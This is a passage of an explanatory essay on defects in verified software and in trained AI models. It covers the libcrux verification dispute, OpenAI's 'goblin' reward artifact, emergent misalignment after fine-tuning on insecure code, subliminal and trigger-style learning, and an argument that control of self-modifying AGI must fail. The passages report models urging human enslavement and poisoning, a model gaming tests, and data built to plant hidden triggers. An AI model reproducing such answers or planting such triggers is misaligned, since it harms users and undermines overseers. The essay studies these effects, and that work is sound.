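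Yang's team also found a gap in CompCert's description of PowerPC processors, one of its targets. Some PowerPC instructions have room for only a 16-bit number, but the description omitted this limit. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with a number too large to fit and still satisfy its theorem. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, rejected such instructions, so the gap did not lead to a wrong result in this case.

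In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code of three distributed systems with correctness proofs. Such systems have to keep many machines consistent with each other. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the proof tools. They found none in the proved protocols.

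De Moura argues that proved components can be combined safely because each meets a specification that the others rely on, whereas testing components separately shows nothing about how they work together. This holds for two proved components with a common specification. But most of the bugs Fonseca found arose where a proved component met an unproved one, and any program that reads a file or sends a message has such a boundary.

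### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026, Cryspen and Symbolic Software argued in public about what Cryspen had promised by advertising libcrux, its library of cryptographic functions, as formally verified. Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code, accused Cryspen of overselling the proofs.

The argument began with a bug that Filippo Valsorda reported in November 2025. Given the same starting value, one version of libcrux produced different keys and signatures on different computers. Some processors have a special instruction for a step in a common cryptographic calculation, and libcrux contained substitute code for processors without it. No proof covered the substitute code, which passed the wrong values. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen repaired the bug without announcing it, and the only security notice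 came from an outsider.

Symbolic Software then reported further defects in Cryspen's libraries. In one, a 32-bit counter that must never repeat would silently return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which could let an attacker read some of them. In another, the proved decryption function correctly reported an invalid message, but unproved code around it ignored the report and crashed. Somebody had disabled the line that handled the report correctly. The company accepted that proofs of the core functions are not designed to catch such bugs, and argued that careful review would have caught them.

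Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, replied on February 12 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that proofs do not make a library free of bugs, that the company tells its users which parts have proofs, and that it was revising its documentation to be more precise. He acknowledged the bug in the substitute code, which he had introduced himself, and said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He also pointed out that compilers can undo protections against timing attacks by replacing code that takes the same time for every secret key with faster code whose running time depends on the key. Cryspen does not prove that the compiled code keeps these protections.

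The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) identified three mistakes in the formal material itself. The clearest was in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. One of its steps takes a whole number y of d bits and calculates 3329·y/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round a division this way, a program can add half the divisor before it divides and drops the remainder:

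⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

Cryspen's specification contained two errors that were not in the program users run. In one step, it added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹, so for d = 1 and y = 0 it gives 832 where the standard gives 0. Somebody had apparently copied 1664 from the reverse step, which divides by 3329 and where that number is correct. The specification also left out a conversion in one part of the encryption.

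The remaining mistake was in a proof, which falsely stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into one bit. By default, the checker accepted the statements in that module without examining them, because a full check took a long time. Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned the full check on, yet Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully proved. The proof connecting the program to the wrong specification had also never gone through the checker.

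The program and the definition disagree, so nobody could have finished the proof, and the failed attempt would have led directly to the wrong constant. Symbolic Software therefore goes too far in arguing that finishing the proofs would only have shown that the program meets a wrong definition. The criticism of the documentation is stronger, because Bhargavan's statement about verified code is true only if "verified code" excludes modules that Cryspen's own documentation listed as verified.

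The code without proofs was the main source of harm to users. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's paper on the affair, lists 13 vulnerabilities that the proofs had not prevented, nine of them in unproved code. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. By April, the company had counted 16 in *The Verification Facade* (2026), including false proofs and unsound assumptions.

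### Whether proof only moves the defects

One response to these cases is that proof only moves defects elsewhere, a worry that *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* describes as kicking the can down the road. An engineer can prove that a specification meets a more general one, and that the more general one meets another, but the chain has to end with an idea in somebody's head.

The usual reply is that any remaining defects are in a smaller set of unproved parts, which many people share. Bhargavan reports that HACL\*, an older cryptographic library used by Firefox and Linux, has 245,000 lines of proved source code. These produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly, accompanied by 1,800 lines of unproved C. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unproved C. A reviewer can therefore spend most of the effort on about 1%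 of the C, although the compilers and proof tools must also be correct.

How much shorter a specification is than the code depends on the program. Sorting can be specified in a few lines, however long the sorting program is. The specification of seL4 is more than half as long as its C code, although it is easier to reason about because it leaves out implementation details.

Sharing works well for the checker and the runtime. When Lean's developers repair the kernel, everyone who updates benefits, and anyone can recheck old proofs with the new version. The attention Lean received in the summer of 2026 probably made its kernel more reliable than ever. But a fault in shared code also reaches everyone who uses it. The overflow that Gopinathan's test uncovered was in every Lean 4 installation, and a single flaw in the kernel would be very useful to someone who wants to pass off a false proof.

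A proof of correctness rules out any fault that would break the stated property, even one nobody imagined. Faults outside that property can remain. For example, a function proved to average its inputs correctly will still include a reading of 999 from a broken thermometer.

Specifications benefit least from sharing, because each project usually writes its own and few people read it. ML-KEM is a public standard with many users, yet the wrong constant stayed in Cryspen's formal version for 18 months. The step that uses this constant should always turn zero into zero, so running the specification once on zero would have revealed the error.

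## What counts as a defect in a learned system, and how training spreads it

A programmer can write the averaging function, or a computer can work it out from examples. A simple learned version multiplies each of three readings by a number called a *weight* and adds the results:

output = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + w₃·x₃.

The weights start at zero. For each example, a training program compares the output with the correct average and adjusts each weight slightly, in proportion to the difference and to the reading that the weight multiplies. After enough varied examples, each weight settles at one-third, so the function averages correctly.

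Suppose the third thermometer was unplugged while somebody collected the examples, so it always reported 0. The third weight never changes, because the training program multiplies every update to it by zero. The other two still settle at one-third. Given [4, 6, 8], the function returns 3.33, like the loop that skips the last item. Yet the training code contains no mistake, and every example shows the correct average of its three numbers.

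Large language models, such as Claude and the models behind ChatGPT, have billions of weights or more, which developers set in stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, a rule called the *reward* scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more common. A problem like the unplugged thermometer can happen at any of these stages.

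### The five premises applied to learned systems

Checking a learned system still requires a stated property, but the property is harder to state because good advice, unlike an average, has no formula. Researchers often ask another language model to grade the answers against written criteria, so the oracle is a learned system too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies of misbehaving models work this way, and that the measured rate of bad answers changes with the choice of grader, cut-off score and questions. When Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared such a grader with human scores on 200 answers, the rank correlation was 0.60, which they consider reliable enough, though it leaves room for a good deal of disagreement.

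Type systems still exclude a class of faults in the code around a network, but they don't check the network's behaviour. A type checker can confirm that a program passes the network a list of the right length. But it accepts weights of ⅓, ⅓ and 0 as well as weights of ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, because both sets have the same types.

A neural network rarely crashes, because it carries out a fixed series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations that have a result for nearly any input. It will therefore answer a question unlike anything in its training. Developers can add run-time checks, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs, but each check catches only what its developers described.

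Much of a learned system's intended behaviour is unwritten. In the ordinary software that Lou and colleagues studied, most silent failures broke a guarantee that the developers had stated somewhere. AI companies publish documents about how their models should behave, but a model that answers questions on any subject will be used in many situations that those documents do not cover. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes an example from the research of Owain Evans, founder of Truthful AI. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect.

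No single answer to that question is visibly wrong, since nobody knows the true probability. The bias appears only when somebody compares the answers to different versions of the question. The comparison uses a metamorphic relation, as adding 1 to every reading does, and somebody has to think of that relation to find the bias.

Proof is the main way to rule out unimagined faults in ordinary code, but it helps little with learned systems, because nobody has a complete specification of something as broad as giving good advice. So nearly every behavioural defect in these systems is latent until a user or tester notices something odd.

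### Where the fault lies

With learned systems, there are several places to look for the fault behind an error:

| Location of the fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| data | no example has a last reading other than 0 | add examples and train again |
| reward | the scoring rule favours answers with a certain word | change the rule and train again |
| training code | the program drops the last item of every example | correct the line and train again |
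| weights | a bit flips in a stored copy | restore another copy |

The same number can be an error in one system and a fault in another. In the training process, the gap in the examples is the fault, and the third weight of 0 is an error in the process's state. In an alarm program that uses the finished weights, that 0 is a fault, and it stays dormant until the last reading is nonzero.

With three weights, anyone can see which one is wrong and set it to one-third by hand. In a large model, no single weight stands for "the last reading", and there is too much training data for a person to read. FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models, has about 11 trillion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute some 85,000 years. Reading the data might not help anyway, because in the thermometer case each example is correct and the fault is in what the set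 as a whole leaves out.

### Whether "defect" needs a specification

*Misalignment* is behaviour that departs from what a system's developers intend. Some engineers with a background in testing computer chips and driverless cars regard many misalignments as ordinary bugs in the work around the model, where the reward specified the wrong thing or the training examples fit both the intended rule and another one. Their remedy is to vary the test conditions systematically, for instance by trying lists with every kind of last reading, then write down the missing requirement and train again. They accept that this fails if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. They also distinguish bugs from misalignment. For example, a medical model that misses a disease absent from its training data has a bug but is not misaligned.

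Others hold that people cannot specify or repair learned behaviour the way they do with code. A programmer can prove that deleting the "- 1" from the averaging loop stops it from skipping the last item, but a developer who retrains a model knows only that the bad behaviour is gone from the prompts tested, and a different wording may bring it back.

"Defect" can still have a meaning without a written specification, because Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what a system is meant to do. People readily agree that a chatbot should not recommend poisoning a husband, even if nobody wrote that down, but they may not agree at all on matters of style. The engineers' account of causes seems right to me in the thermometer case, and it also fits several of the cases below. Their account of repair is harder to support, because training can spread a fault well beyond where it started.

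### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company investigated the model's verbal habits. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. These increases did not look alarming at the time.

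A few months later, staff and users noticed many more of these creatures in GPT-5.4's answers. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Answers with this setting made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did.

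OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company examined. OpenAI does not explain why these answers scored higher, beyond noting that the instructions asked for playful language.

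OpenAI applied this reward only in training with the Nerdy instructions. But as goblins became more common in answers produced with those instructions, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in answers produced without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other.

Reusing the model's answers could then strengthen the habit. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. Developers use some of its answers as fine-tuning examples, which makes goblins even more common. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

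OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to its prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and banned talk of such creatures unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

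The cause was an ordinary engineering fault, and people found it by ordinary investigation, but removing the reward did not undo its effects. Just as correcting the averaging function leaves its old wrong results in the database, removing the reward left goblins in the data and in a model already in training. The added instruction is a workaround that does not change the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it. The investigators were also lucky that the defect involved a word they could count. If the reward had favoured a slightly overconfident tone, a word search would not have found it.

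### Bad code and bad advice

The reward at least favoured things like goblins, but training can also produce behaviour that appears nowhere in the examples. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found this by accident. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had security flaws, and nothing in the data pointed out the flaws.

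The model wrote insecure code, as expected. When the researchers asked it to rate the code's security and its own alignment out of 100, it gave 15 and 40. Curious about these ratings, they asked it about other things. It refused to give a recipe for napalm, but in reply to harmless questions it said humans should be enslaved and suggested poisoning an unwanted husband with muffins containing antifreeze. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

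They also ran comparisons, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect. In the usual tests, fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not produce it either when the users in the examples had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself, and the request before it mattered.

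Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They report that training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect, so the cause can be a faulty reward as well as faulty data.

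Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret, to look for the cause inside the model. One component was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the kind of character who would give them. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, gives a reason the change is so broad. A model can learn to misbehave on only one subject, but general misalignment fits the training data better and is more robust to small disturbances.

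Li and colleagues argue that the effect is predictable and reject the idea of an evil character. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 prompts, each of which a model could plausibly answer harmfully, were from the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was to the data, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the data in another format with the same content, such as turning advice into code, cut the effect by about half on average.

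This only partly weakens the claim that nobody could have anticipated emergent misalignment. The measurement helps someone who already suspects the data and is looking for malicious answers, by identifying the prompts most likely to produce them. Betley's team did not suspect the data. The kind of misbehaviour also varies. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed considerably in which behaviours had increased, so a tester who looks only at the total may miss the behaviour that matters.

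### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A careful reader can reject insecure code or bad medical advice, but would find nothing to reject in the training data for *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. Then they fine-tune another model, the student, on the lists and ask for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student names cats far more often than before.

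In one of Nief's experiments, a model named wolves 8.9% of the time before it was fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, and 50.4% of the time afterward.

The effect requires teacher and student to start from the same base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), and its account of earlier research suggests why. The instruction to love wolves shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can match those numbers by learning a similar shift, and so acquire the preference for wolves. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that nearly all of the effect vanished when that direction was removed from the teacher while it wrote its numbers. The student may also acquire a trait related to the teacher's instead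 of the same one, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so a test for the teacher's own trait could miss it.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time when they removed the standard opening instructions it had seen in fine-tuning. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of the small add-on that most of these experiments train to save compute. This makes accidental transfer less of a worry in practice. But sensitivity to the opening instructions also makes the trait easier to miss, because testers who used different instructions would see little of it.

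The number lists harm one model but not another with different starting weights. The fault therefore depends on both the data and the model, so inspecting the lists alone cannot show that they are safe.

### Bad data that needs good data

The effect of an example can also depend on the other examples in the training set. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) collected number lists from a teacher model instructed to answer only in German. Every request for these lists came from a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on 5,000 of them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the same base model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these lists added, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time when the user was called Michael, and never for the other users they tried.

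Extra training time does not explain the change, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. The researchers found similar effects in quite different settings:

| Behaviour tested | Trained on the altered examples alone | Trained with clean examples too |
|---|---|---|
| answers Michael in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| answers Michael like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
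| gives misaligned answers under the instructions used in training | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| reads a digit with a white patch as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the 19th-century experiment, the altered examples were outdated bird names. In the misalignment row, they showed a model gaming the tests for small tasks, as instructed. The last row comes from a small network that recognises handwritten digits, not a language model. Its altered examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the wrong label 7, and the test used other digits. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised the rate of mistakes sixfold.

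Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the altered examples, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the name Michael always occur together, so the examples do not settle which of them goes with German. Training favours attributing it to the task, because the task is a much larger part of the message and needs a smaller change in the weights. But ordinary conversation does not involve lists of numbers, so no German appears there. The clean examples contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In the model, the share of the trait that appears in conversations with Michael is

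L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here nₚ is the number of altered examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The similarity q is 1 if the clean examples have the same task and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively, with c much larger than a. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 altered examples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 reduces the 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76.

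The formula fits the general pattern, but it does not predict that Gemma, one of the two language models tested, learned the German habit without clean data when trained on 50,000 or more altered examples. All the language-model experiments used small models and fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in large models or in pretraining.

If a batch of data can change a model's behaviour only when mixed with other data, a common way of checking data would give false reassurance. A developer might fine-tune a trial model on a suspicious batch, see no change in its behaviour, and add the batch to the rest. In the misalignment experiment, a trial on the altered examples alone would have shown a rate of 6.7%, not far above the original model's 4.3%. Type checking does not have this weakness, because it can approve two functions separately and still establish that one may safely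 call the other. One possible safeguard is to remove whatever marks the source of a batch before mixing it with others. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the examples in the German experiment, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

### Tolerance and retraining

Learned systems tolerate many small faults, as when Claude recovers from a stray word, and developers can retrain them. Wang and colleagues varied the share of insecure code in a fixed set of 6,000 examples, and the model showed misalignment only when 75% of the code was insecure. For bad health advice, 25% was enough. But the model's component associated with dubious characters was already more active at 5%, when the model still scored zero on the misalignment tests. Some of the apparent tolerance may therefore be masking, in which a defect is present but the tests don't detect it.

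Retraining can correct a misaligned model quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model that had become misaligned from insecure code, this time using secure code. After about 120 examples, its rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) presents this as evidence that alignment spreads as readily as misalignment does. Retraining doesn't require anyone to find the faulty weights, and programmers have no comparable way to fix an unfamiliar bug.

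Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery. They misaligned a model by training it on risky financial advice, and it recovered within 40 examples of safe advice and resisted a further attempt to misalign it. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They used one model and mainly one dataset, so this does not overturn the result of Wang and colleagues, but it shows how easily a difference in the data can be mistaken for a repair.

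Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the repair is complete. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. On the usual questions, the rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero. When they asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer like code, which resembled the original training, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. For a model never trained on the insecure code, it was zero.

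Mixing bad data with good hid much more of the misalignment. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, but to 22.3% when the questions had the code-like formatting. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the good data narrowed the fault's activation pattern but did not remove the fault.

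AI agents can now do some of the retraining work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that each try to train away one known failure, such as deception or flattery. Existing tests for that failure measure whether a fix has worked. Anthropic cautions that these tests are only proxies for behaviour in real use, that the fixes may have damaged abilities nobody measured, and that it did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training. The method also requires a failure already described well enough to test.

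Good training in one area might reduce defects that nobody has described by improving behaviour in other areas. There is some evidence of such improvement. When Wang and colleagues retrained their misaligned model on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, its misaligned answers fell to 0.5%. But it still wrote insecure code more often than the model they had retrained on secure code.

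## Whether errors must accumulate in long-running and self-changing systems

A language model working alone on a long task may take thousands of steps, each depending on the ones before. A future AI system might rewrite its own code or train its successors, so that a mistake in one version passes to the next. Some writers think such mistakes will inevitably pile up until the system fails, and conclude that nobody can keep a self-changing AI system safe in the long run.

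### What voting does to the odds

If each step of a task fails independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a task of 10,000 steps almost never does.

If the system tries each step three times independently and takes the majority answer, a step goes wrong only if at least two tries are wrong. If each try is wrong with probability p, the probability of that is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.0003 when p is 1%. The chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 97%.

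That is still too little for very long tasks, but a stricter vote does better. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, analyse a rule under which the system keeps trying a step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has only one wrong rival, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

| Steps | One try per step | Majority of three | Lead of four votes |
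|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 5% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 99% |

With an error rate of 1%, a required lead of four votes takes just over four tries per step on average. Each extra vote in the required lead allows a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

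Counting votes can also go wrong. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann proved that unreliable parts can still make a reliable computer if each part's error rate is below some threshold. Imagine a computer that keeps a very large number of copies of one bit. In every round, each copy takes the majority value of three copies picked at random, but with probability ε it ends up with the opposite value. If a share p of the copies is wrong before the round, the share afterwards is

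p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

When ε, the chance that a copy flips in each round, is 1%, the share of wrong copies settles at 1.03% and stays there. Without voting, 43% of the copies would be wrong after 100 rounds at the same flip rate. If ε is above one in six, the share of wrong copies drifts to one half even with voting, and the copies no longer carry any information about the original bit.

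In the essay *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving writes that a fairly small amount of error correction is almost as good as an infinite amount. A huge computer needs only slightly more correction per part than a simple one. Michael Ben-Or and Dorit Aharonov proved a similar threshold theorem for quantum computers. Irving expects an AI system that designed itself to use these results and make practically no errors whenever it chose to. He admits that "error" is a fuzzy idea when applied to thinking, but argues that recognising a bad thought is often much easier than having a good one.

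### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson's team tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In tests from 2025, language models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

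The team solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers. Each call to the model made one move. The model received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead, then passed the new position to the next call.

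The team also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they made attempts at the same step more likely to fail together. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps, but this happened far more often when the team kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Even with the discards, one step took 18 rounds of voting, and the team found no apparent reason why some steps were so much harder for the model than others.

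The result depended partly on the steps being small enough that separate tries usually gave exactly the same answer. By the team's formula, if each call had to make 1,000 moves and the model got 1% of them wrong, the whole task would cost about 23,000 times as much, because complete answers would seldom match. The result also depended on each step having exactly one right move, which let the system recognise agreement by comparing text.

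Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Suppose that on one step in 10,000, the model's most likely answer is wrong. Requiring a larger lead on those steps makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A task of 10,000 steps then has a 37% chance of avoiding every such step, which is no better than completing 100 steps without voting at a 1% error rate per step. The separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested had the same weakness.

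Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in the instructions. If it had contained a mistake, repeated calls would have followed it and the votes would have agreed on the wrong answer. They acknowledge that they tested only whether models can carry out a plan, and that some important problems may not break down into small steps. They report promising early results with a system that splits up the multiplication of large numbers on its own. The experiment does show that independent random errors need not accumulate, even over a million steps that all depend on one another.

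### An argument that control must eventually fail

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written many summaries of Landry's reasoning, think that this kind of success will not carry over to artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean machinery that learns across many subjects and that can operate, repair and reproduce its own parts without people. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

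1. The parts keep changing, because the machinery learns new code and replaces its own hardware.
2. Monitoring a part takes more machinery than the part itself, and the monitoring machinery has effects that need monitoring too.
3. Detection lags behind effects. By the time a check finds a harmful change, the change has already been acting on the world.
4. Feedback can amplify a small effect into a large one.
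5. Changes that help a part to last or spread will become more common over time, whether or not anyone wanted them.
6. So no control built into the machinery can guarantee that it stays safe for people in the long run.

Ellen and Landry also expect the machinery to gradually make the Earth uninhabitable, because conditions that suit machines, such as the heat and chemicals of chip factories, are deadly to people. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, named after this theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

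Designers partly control how far the first premise holds. Ellen accepts that computers can correct flipped bits with high confidence, and that backups work well in aviation, where the code does not keep changing. Engineers can also freeze a model's weights and restore them from a stored copy, much as switching the Patriot missile system off and on reset its clock error to zero. Restoring a copy does not remove faults that were already in it. It also requires somebody, or some part of the system, to keep the stored copy unchanged, and Ellen and Landry are writing about machinery that has no outside maintainers.

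The second premise holds for tracking everything a part does, but many useful checks are much smaller than what they check. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one random corruption in four billion, even in a one-gigabyte file. The Lean kernel can check proofs far longer than its own code. In the discussion beneath *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, an online summary of the theory, a defender replies that any check uses a model simpler than the world, so somebody must first decide which aspects of the world matter. Adding more layers of checks does not settle which aspects matter. I think this is the strongest part of the argument, and it is the same problem as unanticipated defects, in a larger system.

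The defender's example is the Boeing 737 Max that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024, even though the manufacturer and the regulator both had procedures meant to prevent such failures. Nobody died, and airlines then inspected other aircraft of that type for the same fault. Much of aviation's safety comes from learning from failures in this way. Ellen answers that there would be no second chance after a failure that caused human extinction. That is a good reason not to rely on learning from accidents, but it doesn't show that such a failure must happen.

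In most systems, though not all, errors take effect before they are detected. In the Towers of Hanoi run, each move was made only after the vote on the previous one, so no wrong move took effect before the check. Ellen objects that an AGI could not pause all of its own code for inspection, since the inspector is part of that code, and that some effects of a new part appear only when it runs alongside the others. Even with a lag, errors accumulate without limit only if they grow faster than the checks remove them. Suppose an error doubles every hour and each check removes 99.9% of it. With a check every nine hours, the error grows 512-fold between checks, and each check leaves it at about half its level after the previous check, so it stays bounded. With a check every ten hours, it grows 1,024-fold between checks, and each check leaves it 2.4% larger than the previous check did, so it grows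 without limit.

The fourth premise is only that amplification can happen. Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped edit, contrasts a gas with three bodies orbiting one another. The random movements of a gas's atoms average out, so its pressure is predictable. With three bodies, the smallest error in a simulation grows exponentially. The post leaves open which of these the world resembles more, and ordinary software contains both kinds of behaviour. In Danglot and colleagues' experiments, two-thirds of the disturbed runs still ended with a correct output. An outcome that is hard to predict may also still be controllable. Space agencies steer probes past several planets and moons by measuring and correcting their course.

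Selection, the fifth premise, would stop errors from averaging out. Petillo compares it to cancer: the immune system suppresses most cells that start to multiply out of control, but the few that escape can kill the body. The comparison suggests that bigger systems are in more danger because they have more parts that could go wrong. But Meyerson and colleagues point out that elephants, which have far more cells than people, are among the animals most resistant to cancer. They evolved better error correction along with their size. Selection also needs variation, and accurate copying leaves very little.

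The argument then depends on the claim, stated in Petillo's summary, that the control needed to preserve an AI system's goals is strictly greater than the control available to any system of any type. Petillo says that proving this is beyond the scope of the post. When a reader asked for the proof, a defender replied that a short version would not convince anyone, because readers first have to understand the premises and perhaps a new formal language, as they did with Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Even if that is so, there is little reason to accept the claim without the proof. The copies of a bit that vote among themselves are a small system with enough control to preserve the bit, so any proof would have to rely on facts about AGI and the world that distinguish them from such a system.

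Other readers objected that small errors need not compound, that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that a more intelligent system should be better at building backups. Ellen answers that more intelligence means more components, and that the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. Irving's threshold supports the objectors, since the correction needed for each part hardly rises with the system's size. But it applies when errors are well defined and independent, and Ellen is concerned with effects that nobody has defined as errors.

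The total risk also depends on how the risk from each self-modification changes over time. If every self-modification carries the same independent risk of disaster, however small, the probability of disaster approaches 100% as modifications accumulate. If the first carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 2%. Ellen and Landry are right that an AGI's designers would have to show that the risk falls quickly enough. Nobody has done so, but Ellen and Landry have not shown that the risk cannot fall.

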